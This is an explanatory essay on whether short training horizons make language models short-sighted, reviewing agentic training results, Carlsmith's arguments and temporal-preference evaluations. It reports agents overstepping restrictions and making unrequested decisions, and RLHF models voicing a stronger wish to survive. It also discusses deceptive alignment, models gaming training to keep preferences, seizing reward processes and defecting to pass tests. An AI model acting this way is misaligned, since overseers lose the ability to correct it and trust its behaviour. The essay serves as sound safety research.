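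The trained model did better after a mistake than the untrained one. In FrozenLake, the researchers made a random move that took the model further from its goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model damage the program so that it passed fewer tests. The trained model then proposed the better next step in 65.7% of situations in FrozenLake and 67.3% in DeepCoder-MT. When both models continued from the same mistakes to the end of the task, the trained one succeeded 51.3% of the time in FrozenLake and 38.5% in DeepCoder-MT, compared with 38.6% and 22.9% for the untrained one. The trained model had little or no advantage in the early steps of a task, but its advantage grew as the task went on.

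The reward helps to explain this pattern because it is the same whether a model succeeds on its first try or its tenth. One way of programming might get 40% of programs right on the first try and 50% within ten tries, while another gets 25% and 70%. Training with ten tries and a γ of 1 would favour the second. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097.

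The finding about single steps is less solid than the finding about recovery, because both measures of step quality may undervalue a far-sighted step. DeepCoder-MT scores a program by the tests it passes immediately, so a program that fails but reveals where the bug is gets a low score. The FrozenLake values count later moves, but they are calculated as if the model will make no more mistakes. A longer route that stays away from the holes in the ice therefore counts as a waste of moves, even though it may be sensible for a player who makes mistakes. Zhu and colleagues could measure single steps on only these two tasks, and they describe their artificial mistakes as stand-ins for real ones.

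They also found that on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the untrained model was nearly as likely to take the trained model's steps as its own. But the trained model gave its successful trajectories a far higher probability than the untrained model did. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since a model tends to give a high probability to text it generated itself. The result still fits the view that training mostly taught the model to combine steps it could already produce, and to do so reliably enough to finish a long task.

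Scoring each step could in principle restore the quality of single steps. In FrozenLake, rewarding moves by their exact values made the model depend much less on having plenty of steps. Few real tasks have exact values, so the researchers also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model, to rate each step from 0 to 10 before the agent took it. This is foresight scoring for agents, but the ratings weren't consistently good, particularly on BFCL.

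The researchers' own method, BudgetMix, worked better and took less compute. It varies the maximum number of steps from task to task during training and tells the model the limit. Because the model sometimes gets only one or two tries, training rewards it for making a good first attempt. With GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on DeepCoder-MT rose from 29.2% to 38.1% with a quarter of the steps, and slightly, from 59.0% to 61.2%, with all of them.

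### What carries over to conversation

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent makes 60 tool calls before handing it back. Those calls all fall between two user messages, so together they form one response. Agentic training uses a discount factor of 1 across these steps, so the first call gets credit for what happens at the sixtieth. But like single-turn preference training, it stops counting outcomes when control returns to the user. If the user then spends three turns getting the agent to undo an unwanted change, those turns don't affect the training reward, so the discount factor across the turns of the conversation is still effectively 0.

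Training without a user may also discourage agents from asking questions. Suppose an agent has to clean the customer list, and it is unclear whether two entries with the same email address are duplicates. An automatic check must assume one answer. If the agent asks, it gets no reply and uses up a step, so it can only earn the reward by guessing. Developers try to keep such cases out of training because they make rewards unreliable. GLM-5's developers wrote the necessary requirements into each software task so that a correct solution would pass the tests, and they rejected search questions with more than one right answer. This is sensible for scoring, but it gives the model little practice at noticing unclear requests.

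Moonshot AI lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations. When a user's intentions are ambiguous, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, which the company attributes to its training emphasis on long, difficult tasks. The explanation deserves some weight because the company knows how it trained the model, but the announcement includes no comparison with a version that had less of this training. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also reported agents that went past restrictions to finish a task. These reports may be evidence that agents pursue goals for as long as a task lasts, but that remains unproven.

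Recovering from mistakes seems the skill most likely to carry over to conversation. Laban and Hayashi found that assistants stick to an early wrong answer when a user supplies new information, and an agent trained on DeepCoder-MT gets a lot of practice abandoning programs that don't work. However, the agent is given a list of failed tests. In a conversation, the user may not notice the mistake, or may only add a fact, such as that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, and leave the assistant to work out that its answer was wrong.

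Users also allow fewer tries. A model that has learned to submit a rough program and repair it over ten steps will irritate a person who has to run each version and report back. Training with a long horizon could make an assistant seem more short-sighted in conversation, because its first answers are worse and it relies on corrections that the user doesn't want to provide. Zhu and colleagues' results with few steps suggest this could happen, although no person took part in their tasks.

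How a product handles hidden reasoning also affects whether a model can plan across turns. During tool use, DeepSeek-V4 keeps all its earlier reasoning, even after the user sends a new message. In ordinary conversation, it discards the reasoning from previous turns with each new message. In such a conversation, a tutor model that plans in its hidden reasoning to test a pupil on fractions two turns later will lose that plan unless it also puts it in the visible response or works it out again.

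Some training for agents includes a simulated user. To make supervised examples for Kimi K2, Moonshot AI had language models play users with different personalities and ways of speaking. These users talked with agents over several turns while the agents used simulated tools. An AI judge checked each complete record against the criteria for its task, and the company kept only the successful ones for the model to imitate. An early question that helped an agent succeed could then become part of the training data, even though reinforcement learning had not rewarded it. This method selects for what works over a whole conversation, at least when the judge can check whether the simulated user's goal was met.

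All of this evidence about transfer is indirect. A direct test would take two copies of one model, give agentic training to only one, and put both through the same preference training. It would then compare them in conversations where asking a question early helps several turns later. Zhu and colleagues' before-and-after comparison provides half of this design, and the rest requires users who can be vague about what they want, lose patience and change their minds.

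## Whether a short training horizon produces short-sighted goals

The argument's third premise moves from the training to the trained model. If single-turn preference training gives a response no credit for its later effects, the assistant should learn to ignore them. This is plausible for habits that lose points, but much less certain as a claim about goals. (A model can have a goal in this sense without feeling anything. Its choices only have to tend towards some result, in new situations as well as familiar ones.)

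### The case for the inference

Carlsmith argues that training adjusts a model according to what happens within an episode, so later events can't push the model towards caring about them. For example, no training process on Earth can penalise a model for neglecting distant galaxies in the year five trillion. Training does penalise a model for giving up reward within the episode for something later, though a model with long-term goals can avoid this penalty by deliberately doing what training rewards.

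A small calculation shows how far this pressure goes. Suppose a model picks whichever response has the highest

(present score) + g × (value of later turns)

where g is how much it cares about later turns. One response scores d points more now, and the other is worth L points more later. The model chooses the response with the higher present score if

g < d / L

In the customer list example, guessing scores 0.3 more now and asking is worth 0.5 more in the next turn, so the threshold for g is 0.6. A model with a g of 0.8 asks and loses 0.3 points, so training on this example tends to lower its g. A model with a g of 0.4 guesses, just as a model with a g of 0 would, so training on this example doesn't tend to change its g. The threshold is lower in other conversations. If asking scores 0.05 less now and is worth 0.5 more later, only models with a g below 0.1 guess and get the higher score.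 With enough conversations like that, training should push g close to 0.

This calculation treats concern for later turns as a single quantity that is the same in every situation. A model could instead learn exceptions, such as guessing about duplicates but still asking about medicine doses, and training would not change the concern in situations that no example tested.

Training also puts no pressure on a model to drop a concern that doesn't lower its score. Suppose raters like two explanations of fractions equally, but one uses the notation in the pupil's textbook and will make the next lesson easier. Here d is 0, so a model that cares even slightly about the next lesson picks that explanation and loses no points. The penalty for moving away from the starting model helps to preserve such a concern, because removing it would incur the penalty without raising the score.

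Finally, the calculation assumes that a response's score doesn't reflect its effect on later turns. If raters consider that effect, asking may score higher than guessing, and then giving weight to later turns raises the model's score.

### Many goals fit the same training

A maths tutor model that gets excellent scores on single responses might be aiming for high ratings, for clear explanations, for pupils who pass their exams, or for whatever a good tutor would do. All of these goals could lead to the same responses during training, so no one can tell from the scores which goal the model has. The goals would lead to different responses if, say, a pupil asked for the answers to a take-home test and no rater was watching.

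Some of these goals extend beyond the response. One argument for expecting such goals is that they are simpler, because "help pupils learn" omits the deadline in "help pupils learn until this response ends". But it is hard to say what counts as simple inside a neural network. Carlsmith considers a related argument about long episodes and doubts that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month".

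The model might not have any of these goals. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did before it got a high score, which could produce a large collection of habits that don't involve calculating results. The tutor would then check a pupil's understanding because checking had scored well in similar conversations. However, a model that plans can adapt as soon as circumstances change, while one that relies on habit has to fail first, so training on varied tasks may favour planning. How much it does so depends on how well the model predicts results, because a planner with poor predictions will tend to choose actions it overrates.

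Ngo and Shah disagreed about whether myopic training makes AI safer, but they agreed that it need not produce myopic thinking. Shah added that it wasn't particularly likely to do so in generally intelligent systems, and he didn't count short-sighted thinking as a major benefit of the method. His agreement carries some weight because he was defending myopic training. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* similarly concludes that designing a pretraining goal to be myopic doesn't ensure that the model's computation or behaviour will be myopic.

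### Where longer concerns could come from

A model has already learned from far-sighted people before preference training starts. The people who wrote its pretraining text were saving for houses, planning military campaigns and worrying about their grandchildren. To continue a story about a founder who wants her company to last, the model has to have her make decisions that make sense over years. Supervised examples then show it how to be a helpful assistant, and the people who wrote those examples often chose words for their later effects.

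A model can imitate a far-sighted person without being far-sighted in every sense itself. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes the model from the characters it simulates. When a model predicts what a power-seeking character will do, the actions it writes are aimed at gaining power for the character, not for the model. This distinction is less reassuring for an assistant, because it plays much the same character in every conversation and can act on that character's decisions.

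Developers also try to instil long-term concerns directly. Carlsmith points out that harmlessness training is meant to make a model care about distant harms, even when each episode is a single response. If a user asks for help with a bomb, the developer wants the model to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. The developer also doesn't want the model to finish a short task in a way that poisons the drinking water a century later. Training on a written description of a character, such as Claude's constitution, can have the same aim. But a refusal alone doesn't show that the training worked as intended, because the model may have learned only to refuse requests for bombs, without caring about people ten years from now.

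Developers may also want a model to pursue results that arrive too late to use in training. In Carlsmith's example, a company wants a model to maximise the company's profit over the next year, but it can't wait a year after each attempt. It can use foresight scoring, which rewards short-term behaviour that appears to be leading to profit. The company hopes the model will adopt profit itself as its goal, although no reward ever depended on actual profit. The model might instead learn to seek the assessor's approval. But if the assessor is good at predicting profit and hard to fool, a model that simply aims for profit will score just as well, without having to reason about the assessor.

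Carlsmith thinks this kind of training could give a model the wrong long-term goal. An assessor might be able to tell that a plan will make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will harm other people. A reward based on the actual results could take that harm into account. A reward based on the assessor's prediction can't distinguish the goal of succeeding honestly from the goal of succeeding by any means.

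Carlsmith thinks that training on longer tasks also makes goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. Even when an episode lasts a month, training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything after the month ends. But the model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, and it could use these abilities to pursue a long-term goal. He also suspects that a model trained to care about a whole year is more likely than one trained on five minutes to start caring about the indefinite future, but he calls this intuition very hazy and can't justify it.

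In one scenario, training would even favour long-term goals. Suppose an assistant wants to write long answers, which raters usually but not always like. If it cares only about its present answer, it writes a long one even when raters want a short one, and loses points. If it also cared about writing long answers in the future, and understood that training could remove this preference, it would write short answers whenever raters wanted them, to keep the preference from being removed. It would then score higher, so training might strengthen its concern for the future. This requires the model to understand its own training very well. Training could also raise the score by making the model want answers of the right length, and it isn't clear which change would be easier.

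### How far ahead is dangerous?

Some people who work on alignment think that arguments about whether RLHF "breaks myopia" focus on the wrong time horizon. A model that plans across one response to get a high rating may flatter or mislead the rater, but it has no reason to wait for a better opportunity later. They worry more about deceptive alignment, where the model's goal extends far beyond the episode. Such a model could pursue its goal by writing good responses or, just as easily, by predicting text accurately. On this view, it matters little whether an episode lasts one token or one response, and an assistant that cares whether the user will be confused two turns later is not a safety problem.

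I find no sharp line between harmless and dangerous horizons, however, if episodes become long enough.

Carlsmith notes that a model seeking reward over a month-long episode would have an incentive to help seize control of the reward process if doing so increased its reward within the month. Although its goal wouldn't extend beyond the episode, it would start to behave like a model whose goal did.

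A short-sighted model can also do work that serves a long-term goal. Carlsmith imagines a user who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. The model cares only about the user's immediate approval of each step it proposes. If the user can recognise good steps but not invent them, the model's best way to win approval is to propose steps that actually lead to the billion. As with MONA, the person approving the steps supplies the foresight.

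He lists several reasons why this might fail. Some plans may be too hard to check, and somebody could fairly easily turn such a model into a dangerous long-term planner. Developers may also lack the control over a model's goals needed to keep them short-term. This last reason casts doubt on premise 3, so people who want to use short-sighted models for safety can't take that premise for granted either.

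### Asking models whether they would wait

In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave multiple-choice questionnaires to pretrained models and to versions trained with RLHF. One set of questions, on "myopic reward", offered a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The RLHF models' answers were about as myopic as the pretrained models' answers. This is the right comparison for testing premise 3, and the result doesn't support the premise, but the models are old and their answers had no consequences for them.

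RLHF did change other answers. The models expressed a stronger desire to survive, and some of the largest shifts were towards liberal politics, agreeableness and Confucianism. The length of a training episode can't explain the shift towards Confucianism. The raters' tastes are a better explanation, and they could just as easily make a model sound more or less patient.

Later studies mostly offered models money. Economists often describe people's choices with a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum x that arrives after a delay d is worth

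x / (1 + kd)

today. A higher k means less patience. In Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, the figure for people is about 0.013. If the delay is in days, a promise of $100 loses half its value after 77 days.

Early studies found models less patient than people. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and every model in *LLM economicus?* (2024) discounted the future more steeply than people did, with sums of up to $1,000 and delays of one month to 50 years. By June 2026 the result had reversed. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found discount rates (k) below 0.005, between an eighth and a third of the human figure. The models and questions differed between these studies, so we can't tell what caused the change. But GPT-4 and many of the more patient models that followed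 had been through RLHF, so preference training doesn't reliably make models impatient about money.

*EconEvals* (2025) had 16 commercial models choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers repeated each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half the repetitions, and calculated the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that ignored the future would have taken the $100 every time. The choices were also fairly consistent, and telling six of the models the user's name made no significant difference across the 36 names tested.

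These rates are close to what a saver or investor might expect to earn, so the models may just have been giving ordinary financial advice. Such advice requires knowledge of interest rates, which a model can have without having any goals about what happens next year.

### Patience in a job search

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) start from a suspicion much like premise 3, that training on users' satisfaction would make models impatient. Their reason is that users like a satisfactory answer straight away, without many follow-up questions.

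The test was a game in which an unemployed worker receives a benefit and one job offer each day. The worker can accept the offer and earn that wage permanently, or reject it and wait for another. A worker with a discount factor of 0 accepts any wage above the benefit, while a more patient worker waits for a higher one. The lowest wage a model accepts therefore gives an estimate of its discount factor.

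The average estimates for open models with roughly 7 billion to 27 billion parameters were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. Taken literally, even 0.8 is very impatient, because at that rate a day's wage paid ten days from now is worth about 11% of the same wage paid today. The *EconEvals* models would barely discount it. The two studies tested different models, but it is hard to believe that both sets of estimates measure a general attitude to the future.

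The estimates also changed much with the wording. When Cook and colleagues described the same problem as selling a financial asset instead of looking for a job, the estimate for Mistral Small 3.1 fell from about 0.64 to 0.18, while OLMo 2's rose from about 0.44 to 0.96. Many models recognised the job search as a classic economics problem, so some may have been recalling the textbook solution. The smallest model accepted almost every offer, which could mean it was impatient or didn't understand the game. The researchers didn't compare the models with versions that had only been pretrained, so the results can't show that preference training caused any impatience.

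### What the choices reveal about a model

Some models choose between earlier and later payments too inconsistently for their choices to count as preferences. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several reasoning models, did not consistently trade off the size of a payment against its delay. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and set a deadline that only the first payment could meet. About half the time, Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the payment that would arrive too late, largely because of the order of the options. Leading commercial models chose sensibly in 95–100% of cases, so mainly smaller models make this mistake.

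When models choose consistently between present and future rewards, they may be copying people. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and other amounts one to 60 months later, and its choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve. The fit improved as models got larger. A fixed discount factor, like the γ in reinforcement learning, would produce an exponential curve. People's choices also follow a hyperbolic curve, which suggests that the models learned the pattern from human text.

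Prompts can also change how patient a model appears. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to focus on the future. The models that reasoned correctly about time also favoured the future when deciding for themselves as AI systems.

A model's statements about its own preferences are also weak evidence, because models are poor at describing themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, on topics such as flattery and lying under pressure. When the models had only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was just 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking them about "capable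 AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models also described themselves more favourably than they described a generic agent. A model's claim to care about a user's future therefore probably reflects what AI assistants are supposed to be like.

Comparing a pretrained model with its later version using questionnaires doesn't remove this problem. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) makes such comparisons for values and personality traits, though not for patience. Post-training changed the models' values consistently on a second measure, but the questionnaire answers didn't consistently change to match. For personality traits, the average correlation between the two measures fell from 0.53 before post-training to 0.28 after.

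Changing a model's internal activity gives somewhat better evidence that its attitudes to time are more than a matter of wording. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) derived a direction in a Qwen3 model's activity from short-term and long-term answers. Steering the model along this direction also changed its advice to users about taking money now or later, a task that wasn't used to find the direction. Something inside the model therefore affects both kinds of choice. The experiment doesn't show whether this came from pretraining or preference training, or whether it affects how the model handles a conversation.

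A choice about money is very different from a choice about how to respond in a conversation. The model never receives the money, and the prompt states both the delay and the reward. In a conversation, the assistant has to infer that asking a question now would save trouble later. An assistant could advise a user to wait five years for a larger payment and, in the same response, guess at a spreadsheet formula without asking what the column contains.

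### A test in which patience costs something

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023) proposes a test for language models adapted from Krueger and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating lowers the present reward and raises the next one. It reports no results for language models.

A researcher could use a prompt to tell a language model its goal in the game, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. The preferred method in the proposal is to fine-tune the model in the game with a discount factor of 0, so that training rewards only the present move. According to the proposal, continued cooperation after this training would be fairly strong evidence that the system is malign and would call for extreme caution, such as not deploying it.

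That conclusion seems too strong. Some of Krueger and colleagues' simple Q-learning agents also kept cooperating with a discount factor of 0, and nobody would call them malign. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that a language model might also cooperate because it is imitating a far-sighted person. The reply was to test models on material so unlike their training data, perhaps in an invented language, that simple imitation would not help. A capable model with something to hide might also recognise the game, since the original paper is probably in its training data, and defect to pass the test.

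The test could also miss a model that cares only a little about the future. Defecting gains half a point now and loses one point in the next round, so a model would cooperate only if g, the weight it gives the next round, exceeded the threshold d / L of 0.5. A model with a g of 0.3 would defect, as would one with a g of 0. Making the two present rewards equal would lower the threshold to 0, so even slight concern for the next round could affect the choice. A model might still favour one option for an irrelevant reason, such as its label, so researchers would need to swap the labels and run the same test on the pretrained version. For conversations, they could use pairs of responses that raters score equally, where only one saves the user trouble a few turns later.
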